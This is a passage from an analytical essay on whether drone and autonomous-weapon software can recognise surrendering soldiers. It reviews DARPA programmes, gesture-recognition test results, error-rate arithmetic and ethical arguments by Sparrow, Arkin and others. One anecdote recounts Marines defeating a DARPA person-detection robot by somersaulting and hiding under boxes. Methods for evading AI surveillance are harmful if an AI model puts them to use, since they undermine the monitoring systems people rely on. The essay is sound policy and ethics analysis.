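### Contractors and tests

FCW lists four companies in the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Company, SRI International and Soar Technology (SoarTech). Their contracts, awarded in December 2018 and January 2019, totalled $22.6 million. The computer-vision company Kitware says that three teams took part, so two of the companies may have worked together or one may have dropped out. DARPA planned 36 months of work in two phases and expected to keep about two teams for the second. It kept only SoarTech's team, which included Kitware, the Michigan Tech Research Institute and Threat Tec.

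In the second phase, the team combined fixed cameras with cameras on drones and ground robots. Kitware's software had to detect people, recognise what they were doing and identify them again when they reappeared, as in DARPA's example. The team planned field tests from 2020 to the spring of 2022.

Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor that helped to run tests for DARPA, says it recruited 150 role players to act as hostile and non-hostile people and respond to the system's probes, which the company calls "elicitations". It tracked everyone's true role and position in real time, filmed the encounters and surveyed the role players. This gave DARPA the data it needed to calculate how often URSA was right.

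DARPA does not appear to have published how many hostile role players the system caught, how many innocent ones it flagged, or whether it did better than a person watching a screen. Even good results would have needed careful interpretation, because paid role players know that the drone will not hurt them and that nobody is going to shoot. They can act out fear, but they are unlikely to freeze or bolt as a terrified resident might, and those reactions are the most likely to mislead the software.

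The programme's last publicly known event was a demonstration on 12 April 2023 for leaders of the US Army's military police, who were considering URSA for guarding bases and running detention sites. Bennett (2023), a colonel who attended, wrote that the leaders were "highly impressed" and were discussing with DARPA whether to test it further in training exercises. No public record shows that the Army adopted URSA, or that DARPA announced when or why the programme ended. In 2019, Root said he was not convinced it would work, but thought someone should try it and pass on the lessons. Few people outside the programme can learn those lessons because the results have not been published.

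### Semantically-Aware ISR

DARPA returned to part of the problem in August 2026, with a call for small companies to develop Semantically-Aware ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). Small drones record far more video than a weak or jammed radio link can carry, so DARPA wants onboard software that sends only what matters to the operator. *Semantically-Aware ISR* sets a target of cutting the data by at least 90% while keeping at least 85% of the video's usefulness for the mission.

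The software will sometimes have to look for signs of hostility to decide what matters. An operator might ask for indicators of "hostile staging" (preparations for an attack) along a ridge. Relevant evidence might include a person loitering near something valuable or a crowd dispersing unusually fast. DARPA excludes weapon release and the identification of named people. The software must give a reason, a confidence level and a measure of uncertainty for what it sends, and the operator must be able to check why it left something out.

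The project therefore does only part of URSA's task. The software flags behaviour that may be suspicious and leaves the conclusion to an operator, but it cannot warn the person or test their response. This avoids provoking anyone, but it relies on passive observation, which DARPA in 2020 considered inadequate for finding threats. The tests will also differ, measuring whether operators can do their job nearly as well with the reduced video as with the full video. If the full video would mislead operators about a person's intent, the reduced version can mislead them in the same way and still meet the target.

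The greater risk for someone trying to surrender is that the drone will leave out information the operator needs. An operator who has asked for signs of an attack may receive a few image patches and a line of text about a man loitering by a wall. If the software does not treat the man's raised hands as relevant to that request, the operator may never see them.

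## Can software recognise a surrendering person? The tests

Software must recognise raised hands before it can respond to them by holding fire or passing the picture to an operator. No public test appears to have measured how well any system recognises a surrendering soldier on a battlefield, though armies may have run such tests in secret. Researchers have published tests of related tasks, such as reading the arm signals of a volunteer standing a few metres from a hovering drone. Software does well at some of these tasks in good conditions, but conditions on a battlefield are rarely good.

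The closest work on surrender itself is a proposal in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues from the German armed forces' university and staff college in Hamburg. The idea is to train software to spot wounded and surrendering people in colour and thermal video from drones. The software would analyse people's posture, then either ask an operator whether to abort the attack or abort it automatically. The paper suggests gathering training footage from the internet but presents no dataset or results. Its eight sample images, taken from YouTube videos, show wounded or dead soldiers, a stretcher party and soldiers in hiding. None shows a surrender, probably because drone units post far more videos of attacks.

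### From video to a judgement

A system would usually start by finding the people in each frame. A neural network trained on labelled photographs draws a box around everything it classifies as a person and gives each box a confidence score. This could already work well from the air in 2018, when the detector in *Eye in the Sky* found 10,558 of the 10,863 people in a set of drone images, or 97.2%. The later steps only examine people the detector has found, so they would miss any gesture made by the other 305.

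Pose estimation uses a neural network to mark the position of each person's joints, typically 17 to 25 points including the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and join them into a stick figure. This removes clothing and background, and a programmer can then define a gesture by its angles. Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) did this in *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* for a rescue drone that turns left or right when someone points. An arm counts as pointing if it is 60 to 110 degrees from the body and nearly straight while the other arm hangs down. Someone with both arms raised counts as "neutral", the same as someone with both arms down, because neither posture indicates a direction. The system would therefore ignore the standard signal of surrender even if it located every joint correctly.

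A single video frame can be misleading because an arm may only be passing through a position. The drone in *Pose2Drone* (2021) acts on a gesture only after recognising it in a set number of frames. *Testbed for Connected Artificial Intelligence using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) describes a stricter rule for a raised right arm. The software waits until the person is in a starting position, then checks that the hand rises through the expected region. A soldier whose hands were already up when the drone arrived would presumably never satisfy that rule.

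Other systems learn whole actions from video clips instead of using a stick figure. According to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), the American military's research agency, DARPA, started its Mind's Eye programme in 2010 to build a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could report what people were doing as well as which objects were present.

A surrender also depends on what the person is holding. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) uses the stick figure to locate the hands, then looks for a gun only there. This suits a security camera, which has to find a weapon, but software assessing a surrendering soldier has to establish that no weapon is within reach, and failing to find one is weak evidence of that. A pistol inside a coat, like the one Tamás Kaszás carried in Tata, would not appear near the hands until he drew it. Ball (2023),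 in *AI & Computer Vision Capabilities for Teal 2 Military Drone*, reports that software from Athena AI can identify weapons and poses at night, but that is a supplier's description, not a test result.

A newer option is a vision-language model, which takes images and a question in ordinary language and produces a text answer. An operator could ask whether a man in the image is surrendering, even if the model had not been trained on his gesture, and the model could also use his surroundings as context.

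When a system works in steps, the errors add up. Suppose the detector finds 97% of people, the pose estimator places the joints correctly for 95% of those people, and the gesture rule is right for 95% of the correctly placed poses. The system then reads only about 88% of gestures correctly, although each step scores at least 95% when tested separately.

### Tests with volunteers

The closest test of whether software can recognise surrender is probably a warehouse experiment. In *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition*, Käs, Burenko and colleagues (2025) filmed 13 people making 14 arm gestures for a mobile robot, indoors and outdoors, with phone and laptop cameras. One gesture was "two hands up", which meant "follow me". A system that analysed stick figures over four seconds recognised it more than 95% of the time. The result shows that software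 can easily pick out the posture when the whole body is visible at close range, but also that the posture has no fixed meaning, since here it was an instruction to the robot and not a sign of surrender.

Drones have done about as well in small trials. In *Intuitive Human-Robot Interface* (2024), a drone 4 to 8 metres from a person responded correctly to 19 of 20 actions and did not respond to the other. Its designers preferred this kind of error to a misread command, which could make the drone behave erratically. For an armed drone that attacks unless it recognises a surrender, missing a gesture is the more dangerous error, because the person surrendering could be killed.

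Pandey and colleagues used a larger set of 119 videos, which show eight people making marshalling signals about 6.5 to 8.4 metres from a hovering drone. Their software used a ready-made pose estimator and the angle rule, and was right in 80% of frames. Most of its errors were false commands, where it detected pointing in neutral frames. This happened in 19% of those frames. After the researchers retrained a modified network on some of the people, it was right 99% of the time on the others, with false commands in only 0.1% of neutral frames.

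That retrained result is impressive because the test used new people. Other high scores may not show how well software reads strangers' gestures. In 2021 Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported about 99% accuracy for ten rescue gestures filmed from a drone, with only six participants. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, argues that Liu and Szirányi probably split the material at random, so that frames of the same person ended up in both the training and test sets. The software could then succeed by recognising how those six people moved, which would be little help to a drone over a trench, where almost everyone it films will be a stranger.

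The viewing angle makes recognition harder than these close-range trials suggest. Reddy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Action Recognition*, tested seven gestures from a US Army manual, including "halt". Their best system recognised 87% of gestures filmed from the ground 10 metres away, but 70% of those filmed from a drone 15 metres away at a downward angle of 45 degrees. Part of the gap may have come from the training data, which included 204 ground videos and only 87 aerial ones. When they trained the same system on ground videos alone, it recognised 54% of the gestures filmed from the air.

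Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-OVO*, isolated the angle more carefully. They trained video-recognition models on 155 actions filmed from drones looking no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal, then tested them on the same actions filmed from steeper than 40 degrees. The best standard model fell from 66% to 34%, and a correction method they designed for the problem raised that only to about 36%. The angle may not explain the whole drop, because the training videos all came from an existing collection, while almost a third of the steep videos were additions, mostly from a different drone.

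Geometry explains why a steep view is hard. If a camera looks down at an angle *a* below the horizontal, an arm of length *L* held straight up appears to have this length:

apparent length = L × cos(a)

A 70-centimetre arm raised straight up looks 61 centimetres long from 30 degrees above the horizontal and 12 centimetres long from 80 degrees. From directly overhead, it looks like a hand on top of a shoulder. A hovering drone can move sideways for a better view, but one diving at its target cannot.

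| Test | Camera and distance | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Käs and colleagues | Phones and a laptop, varying distances | 14 warehouse gestures and "other" | More than 95% for "two hands up" |
| *Intuitive Human-Robot Interface* | Drone, 4–8 m | 6 gestures | 19 of 20 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Drone, about 6.5–8.4 m | Pointing left or right, or neutral | 80% ready-made, 99% after retraining |
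| Reddy and colleagues | Ground camera at 10 m, drone at 15 m and 45° | 7 army gestures | 87% from the ground, 70% from the air |
| Xia and colleagues | Drone, shallow and steep views | 155 actions | 66% shallow, 34% steep |

These distances are very short by military standards. Distance alone does not rule out recognition, because a zoom lens can make a man at 300 metres fill as much of the picture as one at 8 metres. But haze and camera shake get worse with range. The software also takes time to react. In Pandey and colleagues' simulated flights, it issued its command 0.33 to 0.66 seconds after a change of gesture. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 9 to 18 metres in that time. If it could recognise a gesture only from 8 metres, it would hit the person before the software had reacted.

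### Naming a gesture and knowing what it means

Even a perfect gesture detector detects only a posture. A man with both arms up may be surrendering, climbing out of a trench, signalling to his comrades or about to throw something. To tell these apart, the software also needs data on what he did before, what people around him are doing and whether anyone has given him an instruction.

Some designers have ignored this difficulty. The system in *Eye in the Sky* labelled people as "violent individuals" from the angles of their limbs. This may work in staged scenes, where only the actors playing attackers take up fighting poses. Elsewhere, someone defending himself or playing with a friend could hold his limbs at the same angles.

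Vision-language models are the most plausible candidates for the wider judgement. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested five of them on 600 photographs of six hand gestures, pairing each photograph with eight short descriptions of a setting, such as a building site with a moving crane or a living room. The model had to name the gesture and then choose a response: stop at once, be careful, send help, do nothing, or check with a person because the evidence was unclear. The correct response to an open palm was to stop at once near the crane and to do nothing in the living room.

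GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named 98% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53% of the time. Telling it the correct gesture in words raised the score only to 56%, so misreading gestures was not the main problem. Giving the most common right answer for each setting, without looking at the picture, would have scored 58%. When GPT-4o recognised the gesture but misjudged whether to intervene, it usually failed to intervene when it should have. Three of the other four models more often intervened when they should not have.

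The result is less damning than it looks, because the researchers and a few colleagues decided the right answers by consensus, and some are debatable. A thumbs-up calls for caution near the crane, for instance, but for nothing on the factory floor. The test also covered only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how well people would do. For a weapon, it is more worrying that four of the five models almost never chose to check with a person, although this was the right answer for a quarter of the items. A model that never checks would treat an unclear surrender as a definite yes or no.

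Other tests had similar results. Käs and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 written descriptions of their warehouse gestures and asked it to pick the one in each video. Its first choice was right 42% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three choices 79% of the time. Two systems they had trained on the gestures were right more than 90% of the time. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested smaller models on eight short videos, filmed from 1 to 2 metres away, of one actor directing traffic. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gestures and wrong labels, the models scored 0.14 to 0.39 and licensed drivers, the baseline, scored 0.70.

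Bossen and colleagues also gave ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking past a car with her arms at her sides, and asked what she was gesturing. The answer described her as raising one arm and waving or pointing. The wording of the question implied that she was making a gesture, and the model produced a description of one. An operator who asks whether a man is surrendering might get a false yes for the same reason.

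All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do much better. They could still be better at naming a gesture than at choosing a response, because a photograph often lacks the facts needed to choose. For example, even a much better model could not determine from one picture whether the man heard the drone's loudspeaker.

People make mistakes too. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Most resulted from human error, and soldiers often misidentified civilians because they read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour. A fair test of surrender recognition would therefore give operators the same video as the software and count the mistakes of both.

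### Smoke, thermal cameras and cover

Pandey and colleagues measured the effect of fog by adding it to their videos with a standard formula. The share of light from a person that reaches the camera is:

share = e^(−3.912 × distance ÷ visibility)

About 23% of light gets through 7.5 metres of fog when visibility is 20 metres, but only 5% when it is 10 metres. The ready-made system's accuracy on colour video fell from 77% to 24% between those two conditions. The retrained network's accuracy fell from 99% in clear air to 1% at a visibility of 10 metres because its training videos contained no fog. A demonstration on a clear day would not have revealed either system's weakness in fog.

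With depth images, which record how far away each point is, the software was 77% accurate at 10 metres' visibility. But the researchers had estimated the depth from the clear videos, so the software received information that a drone in real fog would not have. In a simulation where patchy fog also interfered with the depth camera, accuracy was 36% with depth and 28% with colour. Battlefield smoke may be worse, since it drifts and can hide a man's arms while leaving his legs in view.

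Thermal cameras help at night and show warm bodies well, but they don't show colour. Devitt and colleagues note that a pilot with an infrared sensor may be unable to make out a coloured marking such as a red cross. A white flag at air temperature may also blend into the background. The cardboard sign that saved two Russians in July 2025 would probably have looked blank through a thermal camera, because ink and cardboard are at the same temperature. Raised arms should be easier to see than a flag or sign, though software trained on daylight video would need thermal examples to recognise them.

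Soldiers also tend to surrender from behind cover. The rule in *Pose2Drone* requires both arms to be visible, so a man who holds one hand above the edge of a trench while steadying himself with the other does not meet it. Pandey and colleagues argue that one hidden elbow can make a whole stick figure unusable, so they prefer software that judges a person's outline. An outline is also of little use when only two hands and a helmet are visible.

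### People who cannot make the signal

A man with a broken arm may surrender by raising only the other one. One raised hand means "attention" in the warehouse vocabulary, and an arm held out sideways means "turn" in the rescue drone's. Software with a separate category for surrender could also misclassify him, while a person looking at the same picture would probably notice the injured arm.

A man too badly wounded to raise either arm is harder still to recognise. The law protects him even if he gives no signal, so there may be no gesture to detect. Hinck and colleagues note that software would have to distinguish the wounded from soldiers who are hiding or lying in ambush, whom the law does not protect. Both may lie still under a bush. Blood, an odd position of the limbs or a dropped rifle might tell them apart, but these details look small from the air, and an unhurt soldier can fake them.

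Hinck and colleagues suggest that the software instead recognise people who are actively fighting and exclude everyone else from attack. This would protect a wounded man who cannot signal and a frightened one who makes the wrong signal. Armies would object that it also protects soldiers who are asleep or waiting to attack, whom the law allows them to kill. The software would still have to recognise fighting correctly, but it would spare anyone it could not clearly identify as fighting.

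People who can move freely also vary in how they signal. Käs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 190 people were given goals but not told which gestures to use. Their gestures differed so much that the researchers recommended a standard set. Bossen and colleagues add that gestures vary between countries and cultures. Raised hands are widely understood, but a surrendering soldier may instead kneel, put his hands behind his head, lie face down or wave a shirt. Training software to recognise one of these signals does little to help it recognise the others. An agreed sign designed for sensors would avoid some of this variation, if soldiers were carrying it.

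### People unlike the training examples

Nearly all the gesture videos in these tests show healthy volunteers who know what they are supposed to do and are not under fire. Simulated people can add variety, but software trained on them does not work reliably on real people. Pandey and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated figures, and it was right 91% of the time in simulation but 68% of the time on real people. In the tests on real people, it also produced false commands in a third of the neutral frames.

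*Video-Based Performance Evaluation for ECR Drills in Synthetic Training Environments* (2025) reports that a ready-made detector performed worse on soldiers because public image collections contain few of them. The researchers improved it by training it further on their own images. Any army could do the same with images of its own troops, but to detect enemy soldiers it would also need pictures of their uniforms, helmets and camouflage.

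A story about US Marines shows what can happen when people move in ways a system's designers did not expect. Paul Scharre tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA was developing a system to detect people for its Squad X programme. According to Business Insider, DARPA's engineers trained the system with a team of Marines for six days. Then they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach it undetected.

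All eight Marines fooled the robot. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they crossed under a cardboard box, and another held branches and pretended to be a tree. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, so it did not detect people moving in other ways.

Every account of the exercise comes from one book, and engineers may have improved the prototype since. The Marines were also trying to avoid detection, while a surrendering soldier wants to be seen. But they did so by moving in ways that were missing from the training data, and a surrendering soldier might do the same because he is hurt or afraid. He may be crawling, staggering, supporting a wounded friend or crouching under a blanket against the cold. If a detector misses a man under a blanket, it won't detect that he has raised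 his hands. A weapon that finds its targets in another way, such as by heat, could still attack him.

### How rare surrenders affect the error rate

Suppose that a detector watches 1,000 enemy soldiers, 5 of whom are surrendering, and that it catches 95% of surrenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it catches 4.75 of the 5 surrenders, missing one in 20, and also flags 9.95 of the 995 soldiers who are still fighting. If the machine halts at every flag, it halts 14.7 times, and about two thirds of those halts are false.

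The false halts outnumber the real ones because surrenders are rare, as threats were in URSA's city streets. If half the soldiers were surrendering, the same detector would produce 475 correct halts and 5 false ones. Arranging surrenders through a hotline similarly raises the share of people who are surrendering, since most who turn up at the agreed place and time mean to surrender.

The rates that Pandey and colleagues measured for pointing suggest how far real systems might be from the example. Their ready-made system recognised 75% of pointing gestures and gave false commands in 19% of neutral frames. If the rates were the same for surrender, 1,000 encounters would produce about 4 correct halts and 189 false ones. Their retrained network, with rates of 95% and 0.1%, would produce about 5 correct halts and 1 false one in clear air, but would miss almost every surrender in thick fog.

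As with the Korean password checker, designers can trade one error for the other by moving the score threshold. The table shows the effect in 20,000 encounters, of which 100 are surrenders. It assumes that the scores of surrendering soldiers and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Surrenders missed | False halts | Share of halts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
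| Low | 1 | 995 | 91% |
| As in the example | 5 | 199 | 68% |
| High | 19 | 20 | 20% |
| Very high | 40 | 2 | 3% |

Moving from the example to the low threshold spares four more surrendering soldiers but causes 796 more false halts, or about 200 for each additional soldier spared. Moving to the high threshold avoids 179 false halts, but 14 more people may die. The detector is equally good at every threshold, and someone has to choose which one to use. How reliable a weapon should be before an army may use it is a moral and legal question that no one can answer from the table.

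The threshold is easier to choose if a false halt only means that an operator reviews the case. At the low threshold, the operator would have to check about 55 people in every 1,000 encounters, and could quickly see that most of them were not surrendering. A weapon that has lost its link cannot refer the case to an operator, so every false halt lets a fighter go, and a commander who sees that 91% of the halts are false will want to raise the threshold.

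The error rates also have to apply to whole encounters. A camera that checks ten frames a second makes 100 checks in ten seconds. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 63% of fighters would trigger at least one halt in that time. Requiring the same result in several successive frames, as *Pose2Drone* does, prevents most of these halts but delays the response to a genuine surrender. It does not help much when the cause of the error persists, such as a branch that looks like an arm in every frame.

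The 1% rate applies only to fighters who are not pretending to surrender. If 50 of the 995 learn that raised hands stop the weapon and raise theirs, the detector will halt for about 47 of them, and false halts will rise to 92% of the total. Raising the threshold would not separate these 50 from the five who are really surrendering, because all of them are making the same gesture.

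## Robert Sparrow's argument on weapons that cannot recognise surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), of Monash University in Australia, considers whether it can be right to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably tell when people have surrendered. Error rates cannot settle this question, because they show how often a weapon would fail to spare surrendering people but not what rate of failure is too high. Few such measurements existed when Sparrow wrote. The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a robot gives a man twenty seconds to drop his gun and shoots him after he has dropped it.

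Sparrow writes about ethics and leaves the law to lawyers. His argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to attack people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender.
2. To avoid this, an attacker has to see what people are doing and judge what they mean by it.
3. Machines will find both tasks hard in many settings, perhaps for decades.
4. The available workarounds either leave part of the problem unsolved or give up much of the weapons' military value.
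5. Such a weapon may therefore be acceptable when a person can check for surrender shortly before the strike, but its use is doubtful when the check falls to the machine.

Sparrow's argument is milder than a call for a ban, and he concedes much to the weapons' supporters. He assumes that machines can tell military targets from civilian ones in at least some settings. He suggests that software might even identify enemy soldiers by detecting a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of something that reflects radar like a gun, but a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

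### The three intentions

According to Sparrow, a person who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent or unreasonable. A soldier who decides to stop fighting but stays hidden in his trench has only the first intention. If he briefly waves a scarf at a distant drone, he also intends to let the enemy know. If he walks into the open, drops his rifle and keeps both hands up, he is trying to leave the enemy no excuse for missing his surrender.

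A surrendering soldier must make his intention clear because surrender changes what the enemy may do. Sparrow calls surrender *performative*, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for acts that, like promising, do something instead of describing it. A soldier who signals surrender in the right conditions stops being a legitimate target at that moment. The most obvious condition is that he really means to stop fighting.

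Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Signals vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides in a war may follow different conventions, so a fixed list of gestures would not be enough. He thinks that evolution has made people very good at reading one another's intentions, and that machines will struggle to match them.

The comparison with promising can also be used against Sparrow. Raising a paddle at an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder is thinking. If surrender is a public act of the same kind, software may only have to recognise the act. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a legal version of this argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). He points out that Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker has no duty to "divine the secret intentions" of an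 enemy. The lawyers Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, likewise think it is enough to recognise actions such as raising a white flag or both hands.

This reply works well for a man standing in the open with empty hands above his head, but less well for an ambiguous signal like the white flag at Goose Green. Wood also says machines can already recognise the usual signals reliably, but he relies on the unproven reports about South Korean sentry guns.

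### Feigned surrender

Sparrow also thinks that machines must judge intent because of perfidy, in which enemies pretend to surrender. He argues that attackers are sometimes permitted to fire on people who appear to be surrendering, if they can reasonably conclude that the surrender is a trick. Enemies could easily fool a machine that never drew this conclusion by raising their hands whenever it approached and fighting again once it had moved on.

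A machine could presumably detect that a unit had opened fire straight after signalling surrender. Deciding how to respond if the same unit signalled surrender again would be harder, because the machine would have to determine whether the first signal was a deliberate trick and whether the second was too. The soldiers may have been sincere both times, and a comrade who did not know about the first surrender may have fired the shots.

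On Wood's reading of the law, a machine could stop for every clear signal of surrender and resume only if the person started fighting again. It would spare everyone who surrendered clearly, but it would also stop for many people who were not really surrendering. So a machine may be able to obey the rule without reading intentions, but it does need to read them if its owners want to avoid being exploited while obeying it.

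Sparrow adds that a machine makes suspicion worse if it cannot take prisoners. He thinks people who have surrendered to it may rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no troops come to collect them. Their enemies, knowing this, might come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

### Three standards of reliability

Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet before its use avoids these ethical problems:

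- **Actual performance:** it recognises surrender about as well as soldiers do in the field, including soldiers who are careless or do not try.
- **Reasonable expectation:** it does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered before attacking.
- **Near perfection:** it almost never attacks anyone who has surrendered.

Sparrow argues that people who judge the rules of war by their results should accept a machine that performs as well as soldiers actually do, because any further improvement saves lives. People who think the rules protect individual rights should demand at least what they would expect of a conscientious soldier. The argument for requiring near perfection is that a surrendered person has a right not to be attacked at all, and that machines have no obvious limit on how well they can perform. Sparrow does not choose between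 these three standards.

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, objects to treating reliability as a single property of a machine. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. The gesture tests support this, since software that did very well in clear air failed in thick fog. Even with separate figures for each setting and crew, someone would still have to decide how reliable a weapon must be.

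### The killing of three hostages in Gaza

No one appears to have measured how often soldiers fail to recognise a surrender, so there is no figure for even the lowest of Sparrow's standards. Individual failures are well documented, however. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages, Alon Shamriz, Samer Talalka and Yotam Haim. As civilians, the men were protected whether or not they surrendered, but they approached the soldiers as surrendering people do.

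*The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023) gives the army's account. The hostages had probably escaped after their captors died in the fighting. They were walking shirtless, and one was waving a white flag. A soldier took them for a threat and fired, killing two. The third fled. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard shouts for help in Hebrew, ordered his men to hold fire and called to the man to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

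Accounts of the first shots differ. The army found that the soldier had a limited view of where the hostages stood. Israel National News, citing the broadcaster Kan, reported that soldiers in his unit said he never saw the flag, and that his briefing allowed him to shoot any suspicious person in that area. An army official quoted by DW said the soldier thought the men were trying to lure Israeli troops into a trap. The soldier may have failed to recognise the signal, misjudged the men's intent, or both. The commander understood the situation correctly with the third hostage, but his order did not reach everyone who was ready to shoot.

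The hostages had also signalled earlier. On 10 December, soldiers fighting at a building heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from inside and took them for a deception. On 14 December, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men later died. The signs were readable in the footage, but the army suspected a trap because nearby stood blue barrels of a kind that soldiers had often found at booby-trapped sites. According to Kan, nobody mentioned the signs to the battalion that took over the next morning.

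The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the deaths were preventable. The men were not moving threateningly and held a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. He also said the soldiers had acted without malice and done what seemed right to them at the time. The BBC's *Hostages shot by IDF put out 'SOS' sign written with leftover food* quotes him telling troops that they were "absolutely not" permitted to shoot people who were surrendering. A machine that only matched these soldiers' performance would still fall short of what their commander expected.

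It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better. Tank noise would not drown out a hold-fire order sent by radio, though jamming might block it. But if the soldier really had permission to shoot any suspicious person in the area, software with the same instruction could have fired just as quickly.

Trabucco and Heller cite other evidence that soldiers often misidentify what they see. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that American forces lost. In Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook women and girls cutting grass for armed men, killing one and wounding four. The soldiers took the sickles for guns, and assumed the farmers were men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. A soldier judging a surrender also has to work out what people are holding and what they intend, though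 neither example involves surrender.

### Arkin's case for doing better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees humans' record in war as a reason to develop autonomous weapons. His 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, offers an answer to the problem Sparrow raises, but it is not a reply to Sparrow's paper, which cites it. Arkin proposes that machines should have to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, without becoming worse at their missions. He argues that machines that could do this would save lives, and that armies might even have a moral duty to use them.

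Arkin gives six reasons for optimism. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It may have better sensors than a person, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, it can combine information from many sources quickly, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

Several of these reasons fit the deaths in Shejaiya, where soldiers had met traps for days and expected another. But software can also report something expected that is not there, as ChatGPT-4o did when it described a gesture that the girl in the picture was not making. Remotely operated robots, like autonomous ones, do not have to protect themselves. This is a reason to take soldiers out of danger, as Ukraine does when it sends robots to meet surrendering Russians, but not to take people out of the decision.

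Arkin's standard also counts only the total number of mistakes. Suppose that soldiers miss 10 of every 100 surrenders and a machine misses 6, so the machine saves four lives. The six people it kills might all be wounded men who could not raise both arms, five of whom soldiers would have spared. Someone who cares only about the total should still choose the machine, but someone who thinks each surrendered person has a separate claim to protection has a reason to object.

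Arkin listed recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" and supported a moratorium on deploying the weapons until the technology met international standards. In a December 2015 article, he limited the weapons to a few specialised uses, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of the Korean DMZ. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice because people there may surrender suddenly and at very close range.

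Trabucco and Heller, who are sympathetic to Arkin, complain that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and machines. They want researchers to break each legal judgement into smaller tasks and measure how well soldiers and machines do each one. Until someone does this for surrender, nobody can use Arkin's standard to judge whether a particular weapon is good enough.

### Three ways around the problem

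Besides surrender beacons, which would help only people who had a working one, Sparrow considers three ways to avoid relying on a machine to recognise surrender.

An army could require a person to approve every attack. Requiring approval only in doubtful cases would not be enough, because a machine that missed a surrender would not request it. But a weapon that needs approval for every attack cannot fight when its radio link fails or when events move too fast for human decisions, and those are two of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. It would also not be autonomous under the usual definition, though an army may reasonably decide to give up autonomy to protect people who surrender.

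The second option is to limit what the weapon attacks or what it fires. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed the best-known version in 2006. His *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and leave the targeting of people to people. A robot would find an enemy's weapon, warn him of the coming attack so that he could abandon the weapon, perhaps use a non-lethal device to drive him away, and then destroy the weapon, killing him if he was still using it. Canning wanted to avoid requiring an operator for every armed robot, which he thought would make large numbers of them too expensive and less effective.

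Canning's idea is to have the robot judge whether someone has moved away from his weapon, which is easier than judging whether he has surrendered. This could work for an unattended missile launcher, but it is much less practical for a handheld rifle. Sparrow objects that anything powerful enough to disable a tank gun or an artillery piece can also kill its crew, and that rubber bullets, gas and other supposedly non-lethal weapons sometimes kill too. People who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with these. Sparrow adds that a surrendering tank crew may climb on top of the vehicle, so Canning's robot might destroy the tank with the crew standing on it.

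Sparrow also considers allowing the weapon to attack only people who are firing, which is similar to Hinck and colleagues' later suggestion to spare everyone who was not actively fighting. Troops would soon learn to stop shooting when the machine came near, which he regards as legitimate rather than perfidious. The machine could still keep them from firing by circling overhead, but it could not attack soldiers who were moving or digging in.

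The third option, which Sparrow finds most promising, is to use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. He thinks the problem hardly arises in air combat, because aircraft have no agreed surrender signal. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, detected submarines by sound and launched a homing torpedo at them, but did not attack surface ships. A submarine that surfaced to surrender therefore no longer matched the mine's target. This protected most surrendering crews, even though the mine could not recognise surrender. But a damaged submarine that could not surface, and could announce its surrender only by underwater telephone, would still have been in danger.

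### Tight and long leashes

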